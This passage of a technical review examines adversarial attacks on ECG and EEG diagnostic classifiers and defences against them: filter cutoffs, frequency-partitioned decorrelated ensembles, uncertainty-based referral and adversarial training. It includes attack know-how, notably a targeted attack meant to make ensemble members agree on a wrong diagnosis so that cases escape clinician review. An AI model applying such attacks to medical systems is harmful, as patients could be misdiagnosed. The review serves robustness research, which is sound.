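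Evidence for rarer signs comes mostly from single examples. *Epsilon wave in 12 lead electrocardiogram* describes a case of arrhythmogenic right ventricular dysplasia, a disease of the heart muscle. The epsilon wave, a small late wave that helps diagnose it, was visible in three chest leads at 150 Hz. At 100 Hz it was weaker in two leads and absent from the third, and at 40 Hz it was absent from all three. Doctors detect this wave in about 30% of people with the disease, and the true share may be higher because so many clinics use 40 Hz.

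The same problem affects fragmented QRS complexes, which have extra spikes linked to scarring. An example in *Fragmented QRS* shows two spikes with a 35 Hz cutoff and three more with a 150 Hz cutoff. *A Digital Electrocardiographic System for Assessing Myocardial Electrical Instability* compares a recording with a 40 Hz cutoff, which misses such spikes, with one whose cutoff is above 100 Hz, which shows them. The second recording was also sampled 1,000 times per second, so the cutoff may not explain the whole difference. These cases show that a filter can hide an important sign, but not how often this happens.

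Pacemaker pulses are faster still, generally lasting less than half a millisecond. *ECG filter settings and detection of pacemaker spikes* describes a trace from which a 40 Hz filter removed the pulses, making it look like left bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's own conduction system. Even a proper diagnostic bandwidth doesn't reliably capture the pulses, so Kligfield and colleagues recommend that recorders detect them at a much higher sampling rate and mark them separately on the printout. A classifier that receives only the filtered voltages may not have those marks.

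### High-pass filters and the ST segment

A defender might instead raise the high-pass cutoff to remove slow adversarial noise. Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues recorded 45 patients without symptoms on the same machine at several filter settings. Raising the cutoff from 0.05 to 0.5 Hz shifted the ST segment by a clinically significant amount in 42 patients (93%), but only when the machine printed in real time. In the recordings with the largest changes, the shift ranged from 1.5 to 9 mm and averaged 3 mm, or 0.3 mV at the usual print scale. In a patient with chest pain, an ST-segment rise above 0.1 mV in two neighbouring leads can be a reason for urgent treatment to reopen a blocked artery.

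The filter distorted the ST segment while removing almost none of the signal. The slowest wave in the example ECG was 0.9 Hz. A first-order filter, the simplest kind, with a cutoff of 0.5 Hz keeps 87% of that wave's height but moves it about 90 ms earlier. It moves a 5 Hz wave only 3 ms earlier. The waves that make up the ECG therefore no longer line up, and the ST segment moves. When the machine stored the recording and filtered it forward and backward, the time shifts cancelled and the ST segment stayed in place.

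The size of the error depends on the QRS complex. A first-order high-pass filter subtracts a running average of the recent signal, so a tall QRS complex pulls the trace the other way afterwards. If $A$ is the net area of the complex, the ST segment moves by about

$$-2\pi f_c A$$

For a QRS area equal to 1 mV lasting 40 ms, a first-order high-pass filter shifts the ST segment by about 0.13 mV at a 0.5 Hz cutoff and 0.013 mV at 0.05 Hz. *The first-order high-pass filter influences the automatic measurements of the electrocardiogram* (2016) compared filtered and unfiltered ECGs from 1,248 patients and found a strong linear relationship between QRS area and the change in the ST segment. The shift should be opposite in direction to the QRS complex, and Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues saw ST elevation where the complex pointed mainly down and ST depression where it pointed mainly up.

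Jia and Liao's SCAR attack worked mostly by raising the ST segment, which created a false sign of a heart attack. A badly chosen high-pass filter could create the same false sign without an attack.

Researchers disagree about whether a low-pass filter also moves the ST segment. *Reliable Detection of Myocardial Ischemia Using Machine Learning* warns that a 40 Hz cutoff raises the point where the segment begins, while 150 Hz leaves a lot of noise. Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues saw no change in the ST segment when they compared cutoffs of 40, 100 and 150 Hz. The effect may depend on the recorder or on how precisely the software locates the start of the segment.

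### Spikes and muscle noise in EEG

In EEG, a spike is a brief, sharp wave often associated with epilepsy. Sinha and colleagues warn that a low-pass cutoff below 70 Hz can flatten spikes beyond recognition and make muscle noise look like spikes. They also advise against routinely raising the high-pass cutoff above 1 Hz, because it can remove abnormal slow activity in the delta band. Even a 60 Hz notch filter can distort a spike, so they recommend it only when other ways of reducing mains hum have failed.

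These are expert recommendations. A search found no study that measured how many spikes doctors miss at different filter cutoffs, but the bell-shaped model gives a rough idea of the effect.

| Low-pass cutoff | Spike 20 ms wide: height kept, new width | Muscle pulse 5 ms wide: height kept, new width |
|---|---|---|
| 70 Hz | 98%, 20 ms | 75%, 7 ms |
| 30 Hz | 89%, 23 ms | 43%, 12 ms |
| 15 Hz | 69%, 29 ms | 23%, 21 ms |

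After filtering at 15 Hz, the muscle pulse is about as wide as the original spike. If it had started four times as tall, it would also be nearly as high. The filter reduces the noise but also removes the sharpness that would have identified it as muscle.

Sinha and colleagues allow narrower filters for a closer look at particular patterns, as long as the record notes their use. A digital filter applied to the display leaves the stored recording unchanged, unlike a filter in the amplifier. A defender could therefore filter only the copy that goes to the classifier. Doctors would keep the full signal, but the classifier could still miss a spike.

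The sampling rate has to be high enough for the signal's bandwidth. Halford, Sabau and colleagues (2016), in *American Clinical Neurophysiology Society Guideline 4*, set a minimum of 256 samples per second, more than three times the usual 70 Hz cutoff. They prefer higher rates, partly because automated detection is becoming standard.

### Classifiers on filtered and noisy recordings

A search found no experiment that trained ECG or EEG classifiers at several cutoffs or sampling rates and reported clean accuracy for each diagnosis. Such an experiment would most directly test how much filtering reduces a classifier's accuracy, and the available results are only a partial substitute. Jia and Liao's median smoothing probably changed the recordings too little to be informative. Hossen and colleagues' seizure models scored well on clean EEG with a 40 Hz cutoff, but there was no wider band for comparison.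 Seizures are also much longer and larger events than isolated spikes, so high accuracy on them is weak evidence about spike detection.

*Robustness of convolutional neural networks to physiological electrocardiogram noise* tested what happens when training and test recordings differ in quality. It used 2,678 ECGs, of which 976 showed atrial fibrillation, 918 were normal and 784 showed ST depression. The researchers filtered them to 0.05–150 Hz with a notch at 50 Hz, then added recorded baseline wander, electrode movement and motion noise at an SNR of 5–10 dB. They turned one lead of each ECG into two images, a scalogram, which shows frequency content over time, and an attractor, which shows the shape of the waves without the heart rate. A network pretrained on photographs classified the images.

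| Training and test data | F1, attractor | F1, scalogram |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Both with all three kinds of noise | 0.65 | 0.77 |

The noise was far stronger than in a 25 dB attack, but a network trained on it lost little. A network trained on clean ECGs and tested on noisy ones lost up to 0.18, while one trained on noisy ECGs and tested on clean ones lost less than 0.05. The mismatch between training and test data therefore did more harm than the noise. The same could apply to filtering, which would be a good reason to retrain a classifier after adding a filter. However, noise covers up features that a network may still partly recover, while a sharp filter can remove them completely.

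Compression may already have removed some detail from stored ECGs before any defence is applied. Kligfield and colleagues say that it can shrink a file about eightfold with an overall error of about 2%, but the error affects the QRS complex more than the smooth T wave. A classifier trained on archived files could also face a mismatch between its training data and the signals it receives at the bedside.

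### How accuracy can hide a lost diagnosis

Suppose a test set has 10,000 ECGs, 30 of them from people with a rare disease that shows up only as a small, fast wave. The classifier detects 24 of the 30 before filtering and 6 afterwards. The 18 additional missed cases lower overall accuracy by 0.18 percentage points. If the filter also removes muscle noise and so corrects 20 mistakes on healthy people, overall accuracy rises slightly even though the classifier now misses 80% of the people with the disease.

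Averaging the score over diagnoses makes the loss easier to see. The fall from 80% to 20% sensitivity lowers the average by 12 points with five equally weighted diagnoses, but by only 3 points with 20, which a reader could mistake for a small general decline. Reporting each diagnosis separately avoids this, but a sensitivity of 80% measured in 30 patients is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 63% to 90%.

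The labels can also hide the loss. If doctors labelled patients using traces filtered at 40 Hz, they may have marked a patient as normal because the filter hid an epsilon wave. A classifier that agrees with those labels will count as correct at every cutoff. A fair test needs labels based on full-bandwidth recordings or, better, on other evidence such as heart scans.

### One ECG at 150, 40 and 15 Hz

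This example uses an invented adult ECG with a normal heartbeat, a small bump on the QRS complex from a scar, and pulses from a pacemaker that stimulates the atria. The bell-shaped model gives the share of each wave's height that remains after a low-pass filter. The R wave is the tall upward peak of the QRS complex. Widths are measured at half height.

| Feature | 150 Hz | 40 Hz | 15 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
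| T wave, 80 ms wide | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| P wave, 40 ms wide | 100% | 98% | 89% |
| R wave, 30 ms wide | 100% | 97% | 82% |
| Bump on the QRS complex, 10 ms wide | 98% | 79% | 43% |
| Pacemaker pulse, 0.5 ms wide | 23% | 6% | 2% |

A filter with a 150 Hz cutoff preserves everything well except the pacemaker pulse. A 40 Hz cutoff leaves the rhythm and the slow waves intact but slightly lowers the R wave. If both waves in the hypertrophy criterion shrink by 3%, a patient whose sum is between 3.5 and 3.6 mV falls below the 3.5 mV limit, close to the borderline group that Ricciardi found. The bump keeps 79% of its height but only 62% of its steepness, so it may no longer show as a notch.

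These figures broadly agree with the results of Buendía-Fuentes and colleagues, who rebuilt an ECG from its components between 0.9 and 27 Hz. The ST segment and T wave matched the original, but the QRS height changed slightly.

With a 15 Hz cutoff, a doctor could still time the heartbeats, but the voltage sum used to diagnose hypertrophy would fall from 4.0 mV to 3.3 mV. The bump caused by the scar would be less than a fifth as steep as before filtering.

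The next table gives the share of adversarial power that the same filters let through. Some values differ from the earlier ones, which assumed an ideal filter. The row for SAP, Han and colleagues' smoothed attack, assumes equal power at all frequencies before smoothing.

| Adversarial noise | 150 Hz | 40 Hz | 15 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sign at each sample (500 per second) | 61% | 17% | 6% |
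| 10 Hz square wave | 96% | 85% | 60% |
| SAP noise | 100% | 92% | 72% |
| Even noise at 0–5 Hz | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The 40 Hz filter removes most of the random-sign noise and only modestly impairs the common diagnoses, but it does very little against the smoother attacks. Lowering the cutoff to 15 Hz ruins the amplitude measurements and still lets through nearly three quarters of the SAP noise and almost all of the 0–5 Hz noise, which did the most damage in Tiwari's tests.

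## Training models on separate frequency bands

A filter in front of a single model discards part of every recording. A defender can instead send different frequency bands to different networks and combine their outputs, so that the networks together still receive the whole signal. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, tested this approach, which they called Fourier partitioning, on ECGs.

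### Splitting the signal

Their group, or ensemble, has three networks. One receives the whole recording $x$. The other two receive filtered copies, $h_1 * x$ and $h_2 * x$, both in training and in use. The filters are complementary, which means that their gains add up to 1 at every frequency and the sum of the two copies is the original recording. The paper plots the gains without stating the band edges in its text, but the filter code is public in the repository *dna ecg*. The ensemble averages the probabilities that the networks give to each diagnosis:

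$$f_{\text{ens}}(x) = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[f_0(x) + f_1(h_1 * x) + f_2(h_2 * x)\right]$$

Noise in one band can't affect a network that receives only the other band, so an attacker has to add noise in both bands to fool both networks. If two linear classifiers use separate bands and have equally large weights and scores equally far from zero, the smallest noise that changes both labels is the sum of the smallest perturbations that change each one. These perturbations share no frequencies, so their energies add, and the total is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large as either one, an increase of only 3 dB.

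*To Tackle Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to images. It uses Fourier transforms to alter the training data so that the networks in an ensemble have different weaknesses.

### Making the networks learn different features

Models trained on separate bands can still learn the same features, since the timing of heartbeats, for example, is visible in many bands. Wiedeman and Wang therefore combined partitioning with feature decorrelation, which they had introduced in *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021). There they trained two networks side by side with a penalty for learning similar features. Attacks transferred between the networks considerably less often, although the benefit shrank as the perturbations grew.

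In the ECG study, each network's last hidden layer turns a recording into 64 numbers, its features. During training, a linear regression tries to predict one network's features from another's. If it explains a share $R^2$ of their variation, the penalty is approximately

$$-\log(1 - R^2)$$

This value is 0 when the regression explains none of the variation, 0.7 when it explains half and 2.3 when it explains 90%. Wiedeman and Wang trained the networks one after another and penalised each new one for resembling those before it.

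The regression needs more recordings than coefficients. Each training batch had 64 recordings, but 64 features and a constant require 65 coefficients, so the regression would fit perfectly whatever the networks had learned. Wiedeman and Wang therefore compressed the predicting features into 32 random combinations, drawing a new set for each batch. Each network took roughly six hours to train. Decorrelation added about 10 minutes, and partitioning added no noticeable time.

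### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

An ensemble can also indicate when its answer is doubtful. Let $H$ be the entropy of a set of probabilities, which is zero when one diagnosis has probability 1 and largest when all are equally likely. The uncertainty is the entropy of the average answer minus the average entropy of the separate answers:

$$I(x) = H\big(f_{\text{ens}}(x)\big) - \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k} H\big(f_k\big)$$

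If all three networks assign 50% each to "normal" and "atrial fibrillation", $I$ is zero because their outputs are identical, even though each is ambiguous. If two assign 100% to "normal" and the third assigns 100% to "atrial fibrillation", $I$ is 0.64. Wiedeman and Wang rescaled $I$ so that its training values ranged from 0 to 1. A recording counts as uncertain if its rescaled value exceeds a chosen threshold.

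They scored the result with uncertainty accuracy, the share of recordings on which the ensemble is either right and certain or wrong and uncertain. They averaged this share over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

### Results on single-lead ECGs

The main test used the 2017 PhysioNet recordings and Han and colleagues' scale for perturbations, where a perturbation of size 10 can change each sample by at most 10 microvolts. PGD and SAP (the smoothed ECG attack) each ran for 20 steps against each of the three networks.

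| Ensemble | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, PGD size 10 | Accuracy, PGD size 50 | Accuracy, SAP size 50 | Uncertainty accuracy, PGD size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.82% | 66.82% | 2.81% | 3.28% | 17.49% |
| Decorrelation | 84.41% | 68.23% | 15.12% | 12.08% | 44.15% |
| Partitioning | 86.75% | 58.97% | 2.58% | 2.93% | 32.11% |
| Decorrelation and partitioning | 85.58% | 58.97% | 5.63% | 3.87% | 67.72% |
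| Adversarial training | 83.35% | 78.55% | 53.34% | 59.20% | 57.19% |
| Decorrelation and adversarial training | 80.07% | 76.79% | 58.62% | 62.37% | 56.33% |

Partitioning alone raised clean accuracy by 2.9 points. With about 850 test recordings, that is only about 25 more correct answers, and a different random split of the data might give a smaller gain or none. The loss under weak PGD is harder to attribute to chance because it is about 67 recordings. It may occur because each filtered network receives less information, so its scores lie closer to the decision boundary. That could more than cancel the 3 dB gained by splitting the signal.

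At size 50, partitioning did not protect the diagnosis itself. Going from size 10 to 50 is a 14 dB increase, far more than partitioning could probably offset, judging by the linear example.

Wiedeman and Wang point out that even their ordinary ensemble resisted small attacks better than the single network that Han and colleagues fooled 74% of the time. But Han and colleagues used 60 steps to attack one network, while Wiedeman and Wang shared 20 steps among three, so some of the apparent robustness may come from a weaker attack.

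### What referral to a clinician would achieve

Under PGD at size 50, the combination of decorrelation and partitioning was wrong about 94% of the time, so nearly all of its 67.72% uncertainty accuracy came from marking wrong answers as uncertain. A device that marked every recording as uncertain would have scored about 94% under this attack but only about 14% on clean recordings, where the combination scored 81.07%. Uncertainty accuracy under attack is therefore informative only alongside the clean figure.

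The method is easier to judge if we suppose that a clinician reviews every uncertain recording. The next table shows the resulting numbers of referrals and unreviewed wrong answers per 1,000 recordings. These figures, derived from the published scores, are averages over all thresholds, so a hospital that used a single threshold would get different numbers.

| Ensemble | Clean | PGD size 10 | PGD size 50 |
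|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66 referred, 140 errors missed | 116 referred, 276 missed | 163 referred, 817 missed |
| Decorrelation and partitioning | 102 referred, 116 missed | 300 referred, 238 missed | 668 referred, 299 missed |
| Adversarial training | 110 referred, 138 missed | 117 referred, 175 missed | 174 referred, 360 missed |

Against the large attack, the combination cuts missed errors from 817 to 299, but clinicians have to read two thirds of the recordings. Adversarial training misses somewhat more errors but needs only about a quarter as many referrals. Against the small attack, adversarial training has fewer referrals and fewer missed errors than the combination. The combination has the highest uncertainty accuracy under the stronger attacks, but at PGD size 10 adversarial training is ahead, at 74.68% against 63.47%.

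They also simulated a clinic with a limited number of referrals. Half of the recordings were clean and the rest carried noise of three sizes. The ensemble classified the recordings with the lowest uncertainty, and simulated clinicians read the others without error. On 12-lead recordings from the 2018 China Physiological Signal Challenge (CPSC 2018), the combination left considerably fewer errors than the other methods. When all of those recordings were clean, the ordinary ensemble did slightly better.

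The assumption that clinicians are always right seems reasonable for small, smooth noise, which barely affected the specialists in Han and colleagues' study. It is less certain for noise of 50 or 75 microvolts, since a P wave may be only 100 microvolts tall.

### An attacker who wants the networks to agree

The attack in this study pushes each network away from the correct diagnosis but doesn't choose the wrong one. Three networks that should answer "normal" may end up with different wrong labels, and that disagreement raises the uncertainty score. An attacker could instead choose a single wrong label $t$ and maximise

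$$\sum_k \log p_k(t \mid x + \delta)$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to that label. If this worked, all three networks would be confident, unanimous and wrong, and the case would never reach a clinician. Wiedeman and Wang's attacks contain no such term and no penalty for uncertainty. At size 50 the existing attack already causes errors on nearly every recording, so the attacker may well have strength to spare for this. The 67.72% is probably an optimistic estimate for an attacker who knows about the referral system.

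In an earlier preprint of the study, Wiedeman and Wang computed the noise on the unfiltered network only, and the ensemble kept 54.51% accuracy at PGD size 50. In the final version, they attacked all three networks, and the ensemble kept 5.63%. The change of attack probably caused the drop, since the clean accuracies are identical in both versions. Uncertainty accuracy rose from 40.92% to 67.72% because the stronger attack produced more wrong answers that the ensemble could mark as uncertain.

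### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training aims to keep the diagnosis right under attack. It looks for network parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss under the worst allowed noise:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\right]$$

For each batch, PGD computes noise against the current network. An ordinary training step then adjusts the network to classify the noisy recordings correctly. The method is slow because PGD has to recompute the noise as the network changes.

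Wiedeman and Wang gave each ordinarily trained network two more hours of training on PGD noise of size 10. On the PhysioNet data, this lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point, and the ensemble was still 53.34% accurate under noise five times as large as any in its training.

On CPSC 2018, which has 12 leads and nine diagnoses, clean accuracy fell from 80.28% to 58.37%, while accuracy under the smallest PGD attack rose from 33.02% to 40.38%. At these accuracies, an attacker would have to alter about three quarters of all recordings before adversarial training raised overall accuracy. The paper reports identical CPSC scores for this ensemble under PGD and SAP at every attack size, which looks like a copying error, so the figures under attack may be unreliable.

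Wiedeman and Wang attribute the loss to networks that are too small to learn robust features for such large inputs. The number of leads can't be the whole explanation, because Jia and Liao's network for 12-lead PTB-XL recordings lost almost nothing on clean data after SAP training. The size of the training noise may also matter. On CPSC 2018 it was 0.025 on a scale from −1 to 1, or 25 microvolts for a lead whose tallest peak is 1 mV. That is 2.5 times the limit for the single-lead networks.

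A different design may reduce the cost. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, combined adversarial training with a final classifier built from units of the form

$$u(z) = \max_i |z_i - w_i| + b$$

where $z$ is the list of features. If no feature changes by more than $\epsilon$, the output of such a unit can't change by more than $\epsilon$ either. The guarantee starts at the features, however, and the earlier layers can still turn small noise in the ECG into a large change there.

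They report robust accuracies of 91.03% on the MIT-BIH data and 83.01% on CPSC 2018 under PGD. These figures are clean accuracy multiplied by average accuracy over a range of attack sizes, so on CPSC 2018 both accuracies must have been at least 83.01%. The CPSC 2018 result is far better than Wiedeman and Wang's 58.37%, but the difference may partly reflect a weaker attack. The gradient of a maximum depends only on the largest term, which can give PGD poor directions. Attacking through a smoother version of these units would test whether the robustness is real.

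### Why training on smooth noise doesn't stop PGD

In their preprint, Jia and Liao compared training on PGD noise with training on SCAR, their smooth universal perturbation. The PGD-trained model had 90.2% robustness against SCAR, while the SCAR-trained model had 2.98% against PGD, slightly below an undefended model's 4.1%. Training on both kinds of noise gave 71.2% clean accuracy and again 90.2% robustness. Robustness probably means the share of predictions that the attack didn't change, since accuracy under attack is unlikely to exceed clean accuracy.

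A linear classifier shows why the protection works mainly in one direction. Noise of at most $\epsilon$ per sample can move the score by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. PGD training pushes this sum down. For any other perturbation $v$, smooth or not,

$$|w \cdot v| \le \max_i |v_i| \; \lVert w\rVert_1$$

so a smaller sum limits the effect of smooth noise as well. Training on one fixed waveform $v$ only requires $w \cdot v$ to be close to zero. For a ten-second, 12-lead ECG at 500 samples per second, that is one condition on 60,000 weights. The rest can stay much as they were, and PGD can still exploit them. Even if Jia and Liao recomputed SCAR during training, it would have covered only frequencies below 15 Hz, or 6% of the available range.

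Wiedeman and Wang's PhysioNet results support half of this account. Their PGD-trained ensemble did better under SAP than under PGD at every size tested. They didn't train on smooth noise, so their study can't confirm the other half.

The 90.2% may still be too high. SCAR is much larger than typical PGD noise, and Jia and Liao don't state how large the noise in PGD training was. If it was 10 microvolts, SCAR lies far outside the range that training covered. They also don't state whether they recomputed SCAR for the defended models. A perturbation computed on the undefended model might fail just because the defended model is different. SCAR often failed in this way when they moved it to other network designs. The preprint also lists 90.2% as the share of successful attacks labelled as heart attacks, which may be a coincidence or a mistake.

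Jia and Liao's explanation is that PGD training smooths the decision boundary. They suggest that naturally noisy data has a similar effect, because SCAR noise computed from the noisy Chapman-Shaoxing recordings fooled a CPSC 2018 model only 8.41% of the time. But this result shows that noisy data produced a poor attack, not that a model trained on such data resists attacks.

### Adversarial training for EEG

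*Revisiting Euclidean Alignment for Transfer Learning in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) says that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean EEG too. Its proposed remedy is to make people's recordings more alike first. Write $X_i$ for one person's trial $i$, with a row for each channel. Euclidean alignment computes

$$\bar{R} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i X_i^{\mathsf T}, \qquad \tilde{X}_i = \bar{R}^{-1/2} X_i$$

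After this step, each person's channels have the same average power and are uncorrelated on average, so the network has fewer individual differences to learn.

*Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT) for Improving the Robustness and Accuracy* (2024) reports that aligning the data before adversarial training made classifiers both more accurate and more robust. Alignment can raise accuracy by itself, so the fairest way to measure how much adversarial training lowers accuracy is to compare aligned models trained with and without it. The 2025 review reports further gains from adding data augmentation (training on altered copies of the recordings).

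In *SAFE*, Jia and colleagues trained a network on data that never left each user's device. Each device computed FGSM noise for its own recordings and also perturbed the network's parameters during training, so that small changes to either would do less harm. They report better accuracy and robustness than 14 other methods across five datasets. The tests included PGD and AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. These tests matter because a model trained only on one-step FGSM noise can still fail against many-step attacks.

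The imagined-movement recordings were filtered to 8–30 Hz, and the noise appears to have been computed on the filtered data. The square edges of FGSM noise add power above 30 Hz, so the network trained partly on noise that the same filter would have removed if the noise had entered at the electrodes. Restricting the training noise to 8–30 Hz might make better use of the network's capacity.

### Altering frequencies during training

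Changing the spectrum at random takes less computation than generating an attack. *SafeECGMatch* (2026), a method for learning from partly labelled ECGs, hides a randomly placed band covering 15% of the frequencies and trains the network to give a consistent answer. This should discourage the network from relying on any single band, which might help against noise confined to one band.

How much hiding a frequency band could help depends on the sampling rate. At 500 samples per second, the hidden band is 37.5 Hz wide and can start anywhere from 0 to 212.5 Hz. About four in five of these bands would lie entirely above 40 Hz, where an ECG has little power, and the network would learn almost nothing from them about low-frequency attacks. At 100 samples per second, the band is 7.5 Hz wide and would cover part of the range below 15 Hz about a third of the time.

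Hiding low frequencies can also remove information needed for diagnosis. *Angular Gaussian Supervised Contrastive Learning for Long-Tailed Electrocardiogram Arrhythmia Diagnosis* (2026) warns that unrestricted changes to the spectrum may distort the QRS complex, which has much of its energy at 7–25 Hz, and calls for explicit protection of the frequencies needed for diagnosis. But never training a network on changes at 7–25 Hz leaves it unprepared for much of the noise that a smooth attack would use, because SAP noise can still be strong at 7–15 Hz.
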